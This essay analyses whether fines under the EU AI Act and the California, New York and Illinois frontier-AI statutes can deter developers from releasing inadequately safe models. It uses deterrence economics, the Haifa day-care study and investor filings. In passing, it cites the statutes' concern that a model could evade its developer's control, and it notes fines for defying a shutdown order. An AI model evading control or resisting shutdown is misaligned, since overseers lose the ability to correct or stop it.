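# Can fines deter frontier AI developers from deploying inadequately safe systems?

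## The fines in force and the decision they are meant to change

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of these companies releases a new model, it has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do. Until recently, the law left that judgement almost entirely to the company. The European Union's AI Act and newer statutes in California, New York and Illinois now attach fines to parts of it, ranging from a thousand dollars a day to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is an open question whether fines of this size change decisions to deploy, or whether developers absorb them as a cost of doing business.

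### What a developer decides

The three American laws define frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties and the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) compared the three statutes and found their thresholds materially identical.

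A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The New York act requires it to cover, among other things, the steps that lead to a decision to deploy. The developer first sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It then assesses the model against those thresholds and adds safeguards where the results call for them. Finally, it reviews whether the safeguards are adequate as part of deciding what to do with the model.

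At that point it has roughly four options. It can release the model now, with whatever protections exist, and start earning. It can delay while its engineers build better safeguards, losing weeks or months of sales and perhaps a lead over a rival. It can restrict access, for instance by selling only to vetted customers or switching off some capabilities. Or it can decide not to release the model at all.

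A developer that withholds a model from release can still run it inside the company, where it may write code or carry out research. Some of the risks do not depend on customers, including one named in the state laws, that a model will evade its developer's control. The New York act uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties, and it exempts access that serves mainly to develop or evaluate the model. But it requires the framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and large developers must send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

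A deployment is inadequately safe if the developer releases a model, or runs it internally, with weaker safeguards than the law, the developer's own framework or the known risk calls for. A developer can comply fully with the statute and its own framework and still release a dangerous model, and the American fines mostly do not apply in that case.

### Current penalties

| Law | Maximum fine | Enforcer | In force from |
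|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
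| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

California's figure comes from Public.law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the Illinois figures come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's powers took effect in August and apply to any company offering a general-purpose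 model in the EU, wherever it is based. Because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, only California and the Commission could have fined anyone under these provisions so far.

New York and Illinois also prohibit large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which mostly covers ownership, addresses and contacts. Operating without one carries a separate, smaller penalty of $1,000 a day, under Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* and the matching Illinois section. This filing requirement is the nearest either state comes to an outright bar on release. A developer that ignored it for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

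The European cap rises with a company's turnover, while the American caps are fixed. A company just big enough to count as a large frontier developer, with revenue just over $500 million, earns about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The European percentage, three per cent of annual turnover, is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. The fixed amount and the percentage in the European formula are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for nearly every company that the American laws treat as large.

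No federal statute has displaced the state laws. President Trump warned states against regulating AI in December 2025, but six months later *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled while the states kept regulating. Illinois then passed its act over strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

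Several proposals could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its backers, released a summary of an updated version, but not yet the full text, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. A Senate draft would override state AI laws outright. After the midterms, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Illinois's act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, once the state has designated that standard as equivalent.

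### What the fines punish

The penalty sections of the three state laws are nearly identical. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or send the state a document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

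Illinois adds a failure to commission the yearly independent audit. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt in New York and Illinois.

The list does not include releasing a dangerous model. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They use this definition to determine what a developer must assess and disclose, but they set no level of risk above which release is unlawful. In New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessment, before or when it deploys a new model. If the report is honest and the framework permits the release, the attorney general has no grounds to sue under these acts, even if the report is alarming.

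One argument for writing the laws this way is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for this reason. A list of safeguards fixed in 2026 might well be useless by 2028. Developers also seem willing to accept such laws. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. They may have supported it because the duties match what they already do or because the penalties do not worry them, and the endorsements alone do not show which.

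The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks comes closest to punishing an unsafe release. Suppose a developer publishes a promise not to sell any model above a certain capability until outside experts have tested the model's defences. If it then sells such a model untested, it breaks the law, even if no one is harmed.

The force of the fines depends on what the developer chose to write in its framework. The statutes list the subjects a framework must address but let the company decide how strict its commitments are. Precise commitments expose a developer to fines that vague ones would avoid, so developers have a reason to promise less. New York and Illinois also let a large developer make a material change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore often rewrite an inconvenient commitment instead of breaking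 it. Having to publish the change is some restraint, though of a different kind from a fine.

European law goes further. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer can break the law by doing too little about a risk it has fully disclosed. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and Stan notes that refusing to answer its information requests is itself an offence. In Washington, the Senate draft would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would therefore regulate the release itself, which the state laws mostly do not.

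### The gain from early release against the expected fine

Suppose a developer cares only about money. It has a model ready to sell and a safeguard that is not finished. Let G be the extra profit from releasing now, compared with waiting for the safeguard. Let F be the fine, p the probability that the developer ends up paying it, and L the other losses it expects from releasing early, such as lawsuits or departing customers. The developer releases early if

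G > p × F + L

The expected penalty is p × F. A company that reasons this way treats a one in ten chance of paying a $100 million fine the same as a certain fine of $10 million.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover has promised in its framework to finish a safeguard before release. Finishing it would take two months and cost $40 million in profit, so G is $40 million. Assume for now that L is zero, that all three state laws are fully in force, and that each attorney general wins the maximum fine for a first violation. The fines would total $3 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay them, it would release early because it would still gain $37 million.

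If the missing safeguard also breaches the European duty to mitigate risk, the maximum fine is 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. If the developer puts the chance of paying that at 10%, the expected penalty is $30 million and it still releases early. At 20%, the expected penalty is $60 million and it waits. The threshold is G divided by F, a little over 13%. Other losses lower it. If the developer also expects to lose $15 million in business, it waits once the chance of the fine passes about 8%.

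The state result is less certain because none of the three penalty sections defines how to count violations. A court might treat one early release as a single violation, or it might count each broken commitment or misleading statement separately. Under New York's scale, it would take 15 violations to push the total past $40 million. A company that ignored its entire framework could conceivably commit that many, but an ordinary case would involve far fewer. Actual fines may also fall below the caps, since each state ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

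G also differs from duty to duty. Publishing a transparency report costs a large company little, and Latham & Watkins expect compliance programmes built for California and New York to fit Illinois with modest adjustments. A $1 million cap may be plenty for that kind of paperwork. The same cap applies to a first failure to follow the framework, where compliance can mean holding back a product for months, so it may have almost no effect on deployment decisions. Hiding a serious incident falls somewhere between the two, because the report costs almost nothing to file but disclosing the incident could be very expensive.

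The inequality includes harm to outsiders only if that harm leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business for the company. It also omits the motives of employees who care about safety for its own sake, and of executives who would accept a fine paid from company funds but dread being named in an investigation. It is useful mainly because it shows what a fine has to outweigh, and because most disagreements about fines concern one of its terms.

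### Deterrence and settlements

Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the company that pays it. New York and Illinois strengthen it by raising the fine from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for a second. California does not raise its fine for a second violation.

General deterrence is the effect a penalty has on others who see it. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so each would hear of a fine against another. But with so few companies, cases may be rare, and it is hard to estimate the expected cost of a fine that nobody has seen imposed.

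Much of the evidence on companies that reoffend comes from criminal cases that prosecutors settled without a trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges and then drop them if the company meets the agreement's terms for a fixed period. The terms often include a fine and a compliance programme. If the company breaks them, prosecutors can pursue the charges they have already filed.

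In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the company accepts similar terms but prosecutors do not file charges, though they can if the company breaks the agreement. The state AI laws provide for civil penalties and mention neither arrangement, so DPAs and NPAs offer only indirect evidence about AI developers.

There are four competing views on how the comparison turns out for frontier developers. Some hold that fines do deter if legislators set F high enough and enforcers make p substantial. Others say that companies treat fines as a price, paying when they must and carrying on as before. A more pessimistic group thinks that no fine can be large enough, because an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer could pay. Still others argue that the fine matters less than what comes with it, such as the investigation, the bad publicity and a regulator's power to take the model off the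 market.

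## The view that fines deter if they are large enough

The economist Gary Becker gave this view its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying, so a government can discourage an offence by increasing either the punishment or the chance of receiving it. Increasing the chance means paying for more investigators, auditors and courts, while increasing a fine costs almost nothing. Becker preferred fines to prison wherever the offender could pay, and his analysis suggests combining heavy fines with fairly sparing enforcement.

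Becker accepted that a fine is a price for an offence, and said the same is true of any other punishment. If a company pays its fines and carries on as before, a follower of Becker would conclude that the fines were too low.

### Two ways to set the amount

In *Punitive Damages* (1998) and *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked out how large a fine should be. Let h be the harm to others expected at the time of the decision, and let g be the violator's gain. For an early release, g is the G in the earlier inequality, which becomes g > p × F if other losses are zero.

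Suppose lawmakers want the company to treat harm to other people as if it were its own loss. The expected penalty then has to equal the expected harm, so p × F = h, and

F = h / p

Under this harm-based fine, the company releases early only if g is greater than h. Economists call this the optimal penalty.

Lawmakers may instead want to stop the conduct altogether. The expected penalty then has to exceed the gain, which gives a gain-based fine:

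F > g / p

Suppose an early release earns a developer an extra $200 million and does $500 million of expected harm, and the developer has a one in ten chance of having to pay a fine. The harm-based fine would be $5 billion and the gain-based fine just over $2 billion. Either would deter the developer from releasing early.

Both amounts are very sensitive to p:

| Chance of paying | Harm-based fine | Gain-based fine must exceed |
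|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $800 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $400 million |
| 100% | $500 million | $200 million |

Better detection therefore allows much smaller fines. If audits raised the chance that a violator pays from 10% to 50%, lawmakers could cut the fine by four-fifths and deter just as well. Polinsky and Shavell applied the same reasoning to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. They saw no reason to make Exxon pay more than the harm it caused, because it had almost no chance of escaping liability for such a visible accident.

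An AI release with an expected harm of $500 million could have a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. Ninety-nine in a hundred such releases would do no damage, so a regulator that waited for damage could not fine their developers. A fine for the violation itself, as under the state AI laws, can apply even when no damage occurs.

The harm-based rule suits conduct that sometimes does more good than harm. If the missing safeguard protected against only $100 million of expected harm, the fine would be $1 billion and the expected penalty $100 million. The developer would release early, which on these numbers would bring a net benefit to society of $100 million. A gain-based fine would have prevented that release. The gain-based rule suits conduct that has no social value, such as hiding a safety incident or lying in a transparency report, because a regulator can make such conduct unprofitable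 without knowing how much harm it did.

For frontier models, g is also much easier to estimate than h. A developer's sales forecasts show roughly what two months' delay would cost, while estimating h requires a probability for disasters that have never happened. But smaller mistakes can make a gain-based fine too low to deter, which is one reason Polinsky and Shavell generally preferred to base liability on harm. If the regulator underestimates the $200 million gain by a tenth, the fine is about $1.8 billion, the expected penalty is $180 million, and the developer releases early. The harm-based fine would still deter this release if the regulator had overlooked half the harm. A regulator that cannot estimate harm well should probably treat g / p as a floor and set the fine well above it.

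### What has to be true of the company

The argument assumes that companies compare costs and gains. One objection is that frontier developers are not ordinary profit-seekers. Some of their leaders believe they are in a race with historic stakes and might release a model because a rival is about to. A defender of fines can reply that such a company still weighs costs against gains but puts a very high value on the gain. This reply is consistent with the theory, but it implies absurdly large fines. If executives think that reaching some capability first is worth $100 billion, a gain-based fine with a one in ten chance of being paid has to exceed $1 trillion to deter them.

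The company's behaviour also depends on its own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value while the AI laws are so new. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September, so developers at least know that they are being watched. Supporters of fines would add that regulators can publish audit schedules and announce their cases. Until they do, a cautious company may overestimate p and an optimistic one may treat it as zero.

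The view also assumes that the company can pay the fine and that its managers act in its interest. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages cannot motivate a company to take care against harms larger than its capitalization. A manager who earns a bonus for a launch may have left the company before it is fined.

### Fines that are too high

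A large enough fine could also stop releases that would do more good than harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil considers a similar worry about liability in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). Weil answers that developers would pay only for the harm they cause, so any model whose social value exceeds its social cost should still be profitable to build.

A fine equal to the expected harm leads to the right release decision only if the developer collects most of the value. Suppose an early release brings the developer $200 million and its users another $600 million, and does $500 million of expected harm. Society would gain a net $300 million, but the developer would hold the model back because the fine exceeds its own $200 million gain. In other cases, the developer's gain, g, may overstate what society would lose from a delay, because some of the profit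 from releasing first comes out of rivals' sales and adds nothing to total welfare.

Enforcement mistakes make over-deterrence worse. Polinsky and Shavell showed that punishing companies that obeyed the law also weakens deterrence, because it narrows the gap between the costs of obeying and disobeying. Suppose a developer that obeys the law still has a 2% chance of being fined. With a $5 billion fine, it faces an expected penalty of $100 million on each release. The gain-based fine must also rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, because disobeying now raises the chance of being fined by only eight percentage points, from 2% to 10%.

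Vague duties make such mistakes more likely. SB 1047, the California bill that Weil was discussing, would have required "appropriate" cybersecurity. Weil expected some open-source developers to hold back in case regulators found their practices inappropriate, but thought this was justified for models that could do enormous damage. Others could reasonably disagree, since open models have many harmless uses.

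The worry about over-deterrence is therefore strongest where compliance is a matter of judgement, as it is with the European duty to mitigate systemic risk. It is a much weaker objection to heavy fines for concealing an incident or making a false statement, because a developer can avoid those violations without giving up a useful model. The main remaining danger is a fine for an honest mistake, and the New York and Illinois exemptions for reasonable statements made in good faith address part of it.

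### Formal models of penalties in AI markets

Two papers from October 2026 test parts of this reasoning in mathematical models of AI companies. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a provider that rents its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, and then bargains with each business over fees. The businesses can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. When the model makes a harmful mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice, the business using it bears the cost. Each business's cost per unit of output is

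c = a + b / nᵝ

Here n is the effective amount of safety data behind the model, β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents, b is how much those accidents cost, and a is all other costs.

Larger fines for accidents raise b, the cost of accidents, and Tsoy finds that total safety investment rises with b, though the effect weakens as fines grow. Where the businesses do the additional training themselves, their total investment is proportional to b^(1/(1 + β)). If β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents increases investment by about 41% and reduces accidents by about 29%. An audit that enforces a minimum level of safety also raises investment if the minimum is above what companies would otherwise choose. Fines and audits both reduce profits, and Tsoy notes that a strict enough rule could drive the provider out of the market.

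These results support the deterrence view less than they may seem to. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and fines large enough to make companies comply, so the analysis shows only how companies spend once they have to comply. It also covers only smaller errors that more training data can steadily reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risk, which is the main concern of the frontier laws. Even the direction of the effect depends on modelling choices. Tsoy discusses an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business, in which weak safety rules reduce investment.

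In the other paper, detection is uncertain. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study a company that trains a cheap model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one. The more the company copies, the more likely it is to be caught. They prove that, for any price the rival charges for its model, a large enough finite penalty stops the copying completely. This is close to Becker's argument, except that the probability of detection, p, rises with the scale of the offence.

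Stopping the copying harms users, because the original developer can charge monopoly prices once the copier has gone. Where nobody can reliably detect copying, Sen and colleagues turn from penalties to a commercial defence, in which the developer releases a cheaper distilled version of its own model. Copying is probably easier to detect than a skipped safeguard, because the copier sends its queries through the servers of a company that has a strong incentive to look for them. When a developer skips a safeguard, most of the evidence stays inside the company, and outsiders may not know to look for it.

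### Proposals for larger penalties

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which tied maximum fines to the cost of training the model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and the fine for any later violation at 30%. The caps covered violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. A $100 million fine would not deter the early release in the example, which gains the developer $200 million, even if the developer were certain to pay. A $300 million fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above two in three.

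Weil objected to using training cost at all, arguing that the penalty should follow risk and that training cost may be only weakly related to it. If training became cheaper, the cap for a model with a given dangerous capability would fall while the danger stayed the same. Still, a court can calculate training cost but not the probability of a catastrophe. A company that spends more on a model also presumably expects to earn more from it, so training cost is a better rough guide to g than to h.

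Several bills in Congress use daily fines. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would create a safety board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reported that developers would also have to share new models with the federal government before releasing them. The sponsors and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

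The table compares this bill with others from the same Congress. The figures for Warner's earlier bill come from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), and those for the FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Office of Representative Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI* covers the AI Kill Switch Act.

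| Bill | Fine per day | One violation lasting 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's earlier bill | at least $100,000 | at least $6 million |
| Schatz–Warner | up to $250,000 | up to $15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | up to $1 million | up to $60 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | at least $1 million | at least $60 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | up to $2 million | up to $120 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order | up to $20 million | up to $1.2 billion |

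A daily fine grows with the length of the violation, as the profit from an early release usually does. If the developer in the example earns its extra $200 million over 60 days, it gains about $3.3 million a day. To deter the developer, a daily fine would have to exceed that amount if payment were certain, and $33 million if the chance of payment were one in ten. The Schatz–Warner maximum for a single violation is less than a tenth of the daily gain. Fines for simultaneous violations would add up, and the bills that set only a minimum allow larger fines.

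Of the stated rates, only the $20 million for defying a shutdown order is clearly high enough. A company could hardly hide that it was still running a model the government had ordered it to shut down, so p would be close to one. Similarly, once a regulator has found any continuing violation, the developer is likely to pay a daily fine for each further day, which gives it a reason to fix the problem if the daily rate exceeds what it earns by leaving the problem alone.

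Weil's own proposal, strict liability, relies less on the government to specify the right safeguards. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every rule in a statute and still cause a disaster. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. That would give it a reason to look for better safeguards than the law requires.

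Strict liability alone does not deal with what Weil calls uninsurable risk, meaning harm so large that paying for it would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil would address this risk with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a system caused limited harm but revealed a danger of far worse, the court would base the punitive award on the size of the uninsurable risk.

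Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and the developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. Compensation then adds only $100 million to the developer's expected costs, which leaves $400 million of expected harm that it can ignore. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a small accident that exposes the same defect. Punitive damages of $4 billion after such an accident would add the missing $400 million, and the developer would no longer release early for a $200 million gain. This is the harm-based rule, with p as the chance of such an accident. If that chance is below 4%, the award would have to exceed the $10 billion available to pay it.

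American courts would be reluctant to go this far. If the small accident did $20 million of damage, a $4 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts seldom extend strict liability to new activities, that victims may struggle to trace their injuries to a particular model, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. They would rather see tort law supplement regulation than replace it. Legislation could remove some of these obstacles. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

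Weil would also require developers of hazardous models to carry liability insurance, with higher minimum cover for more capable models. More of the harm could then be paid for, at least up to the largest policy that insurers will write. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover it at an affordable price. A developer deciding whether to deploy would know it had to pay the premium, whereas it might escape a fine, so the premium would affect the decision even if the developer never expected to be caught.

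## The view that companies treat fines as a price

Followers of Becker say that a fine that fails to deter was too small. Critics of corporate fines think the option to pay is itself a problem, because a company that can pay to break a rule starts to treat the rule as something it can buy its way out of. They say its lawyers estimate the fine, its finance department budgets for it, and people stop discussing whether the release is safe. A larger fine changes the estimate, but companies have several ways to shield the people who make the decision from the cost. These critics point to companies that settle one case and are soon under investigation in another.

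### Prices and sanctions

The distinction behind this view comes from *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984). A price is what someone pays to do what is permitted, while a sanction is a punishment for doing what is forbidden. The teaching site Living Economics illustrates the difference with parking and drunk driving. Many drivers regard a parking ticket as the price of convenience, but hardly anyone thinks a drunk driver who can afford the fine is entitled to drive.

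Cooter argued that prices and sanctions also affect behaviour differently. Suppose the law calls for eight weeks of safety testing, and each week costs a developer $20 million in profit. Under a price, the developer pays a charge for every week it skips. It does all the testing if the expected charge is $25 million a week and none if it is $15 million, so a modest error by lawmakers in setting the charge reverses the outcome. Under a sanction, the developer faces a single large penalty for stopping short of eight weeks. Skipping all the tests would save $160 million, so the developer completes them whether the expected penalty is $200 million or $1 billion.

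Cooter concluded that prices work better when lawmakers can measure the harm but do not know what conduct is best, and that sanctions work better when they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm. A sanction is clearly the better fit for the duty to report a safety incident. The decision to release a model is harder to classify, because lawmakers can neither measure the expected harm well nor say exactly which safeguards are enough. The state laws avoid this problem by letting each developer write much of the standard in its own framework.

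A sanction that is too small works as a price, whatever the statute calls it. A developer that saves $160 million by skipping its tests and pays $3 million in state fines has in effect bought permission to skip them. New York and Illinois treat the fine as more than a price in one respect, since they triple the maximum for a repeat violation, while sellers do not normally charge returning customers more.

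### The day-care experiment

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that people can come to see a fine as a price. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late, and added the fines to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four centres never charged a fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

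| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals at the fined centres rose for several weeks and then levelled off. They averaged about 18.5 over the last eight weeks of the fine and almost the same after it ended, so removing the fine did not restore punctuality.

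Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they still believed this after the fine ended. The other is that social norms changed. Parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

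The researchers expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness, and theirs was less than the cost of an hour's babysitting. Their result may also be fragile. When other researchers described the same situation to online survey respondents, the fine reduced lateness, and lateness returned to its earlier level once the fine was removed. Survey answers may not match how parents behave, but the conflicting result is a reason not to rely too heavily on a study of ten day-care centres.

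The explanation from social norms probably applies less to a developer than to parents, because a developer compares costs and profits whether or not anyone fines it. It may still apply to the developer's employees. An engineer who objects to breaking a published promise could find it harder to win the argument once a colleague can answer that the maximum fine is $1 million.

The explanation based on information applies better to AI developers. Before these laws, a developer considering a reckless release had little idea how a government would react. A published cap on fines reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because prosecutors can still use other laws and legislators can pass harsher ones.

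Living Economics attributes the day-care result partly to how the centres charged the fine. The amount was flat, it appeared on an ordinary monthly bill, and few people knew who had paid. A state attorney general would sue a developer in public and seek a fine that reflected the seriousness of the violation. Developers are therefore less likely than the parents to see the fine as a routine charge, at least while cases are rare.

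### How companies absorb fines

The simplest way to absorb a fine is to budget for it. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by the end of 2025. Some of that could go towards complaints about sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The reserve covered litigation generally, and accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and can be estimated. A reserve is therefore poor evidence that managers are indifferent to the conduct that led to it, though it does mean that they expect the eventual payment.

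Whether customers end up paying for a fine, as critics often say they do, depends on the kind of fine. A one-off fine for a past release does not change the company's most profitable price from then on. If one developer raised its prices to recover the money, it would lose customers to its rivals. A charge that grows with every sale and falls on all developers works more like a tax, so companies can usually pass part of it on to customers. The state AI fines apply to violations, not sales, so developers probably could not pass on much of them.

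Developers could also insure against fines where the law allows it. Many courts refuse to enforce insurance against punitive fines, especially for deliberate violations, although the rules vary and policies commonly cover legal costs and compensation. An insurer could easily afford a $1 million fine, but Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurance need not weaken deterrence if the insurer inspects a developer's safeguards and charges more for poor ones. If every developer pays the same premium, the incentive to improve safeguards disappears.

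The most serious problem is that shareholders pay the fine while managers make the decision. The earlier developer, with $10 billion in turnover, can gain $40 million by releasing two months early, but has a 20% chance of paying a $300 million European fine. Early release would lose the company $20 million on average, so its shareholders would want it to wait. But suppose the executive in charge owns 0.1% of the shares and earns a $500,000 bonus for launching on time. The executive's share of the expected loss is $20,000, so releasing early leaves the executive $480,000 better off.

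Shareholders can respond by changing the bonus or replacing the executive, but at some developers they have limited power to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a special share that its seven co-founders hold through a company they own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. With this much control, the founders could delay a profitable model for safety reasons even if ordinary shareholders would object. They could also ignore a fine that would get other executives fired.

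### Whether paying is a failure

An economist can agree that companies pay fines and carry on, but see no problem with it. If the fine equals the harm, a company that still chooses to pay must gain more than others lose. Even passing the cost to customers can be desirable, because the product's price then reflects its risks. By this argument, only two of the critics' complaints matter: that the fine is smaller than the harm, and that it doesn't fall on the people who make the decisions.

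The reply assumes that money can make up for the harm. Many lawyers would dispute this in terms drawn from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a liability rule, a person may take or damage what belongs to someone else if they pay a value that a court sets. Under a property rule, they need the owner's consent first. Calabresi and Melamed argued that if courts charged thieves only the value of what they stole, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule at will. Criminal law therefore punishes theft more heavily than the value of the goods would suggest.

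A harm-based fine for an unsafe release applies a liability rule to other people's lives, which means a developer may endanger them if it pays for the harm. The people at risk have not agreed to any price, no payment can bring back those who die, and the fine goes to the state rather than to the victims.

Taken literally, this rejoinder would rule out driving, hospitals and chemical plants, all of which impose small risks of death on people who never individually agreed to them. Society accepts those risks as long as the people creating them follow rules about how much care to take. The rejoinder is therefore most convincing when a company knowingly breaks such a rule, because the company has then replaced the public's terms with its own. It is much less convincing when a company takes a disclosed risk that no rule forbids.

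### What developers tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, so their filings might show how seriously they take fines. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and that 93 of the document's 335 pages list risks. Anthropic warns that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. It also warns that its stance on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

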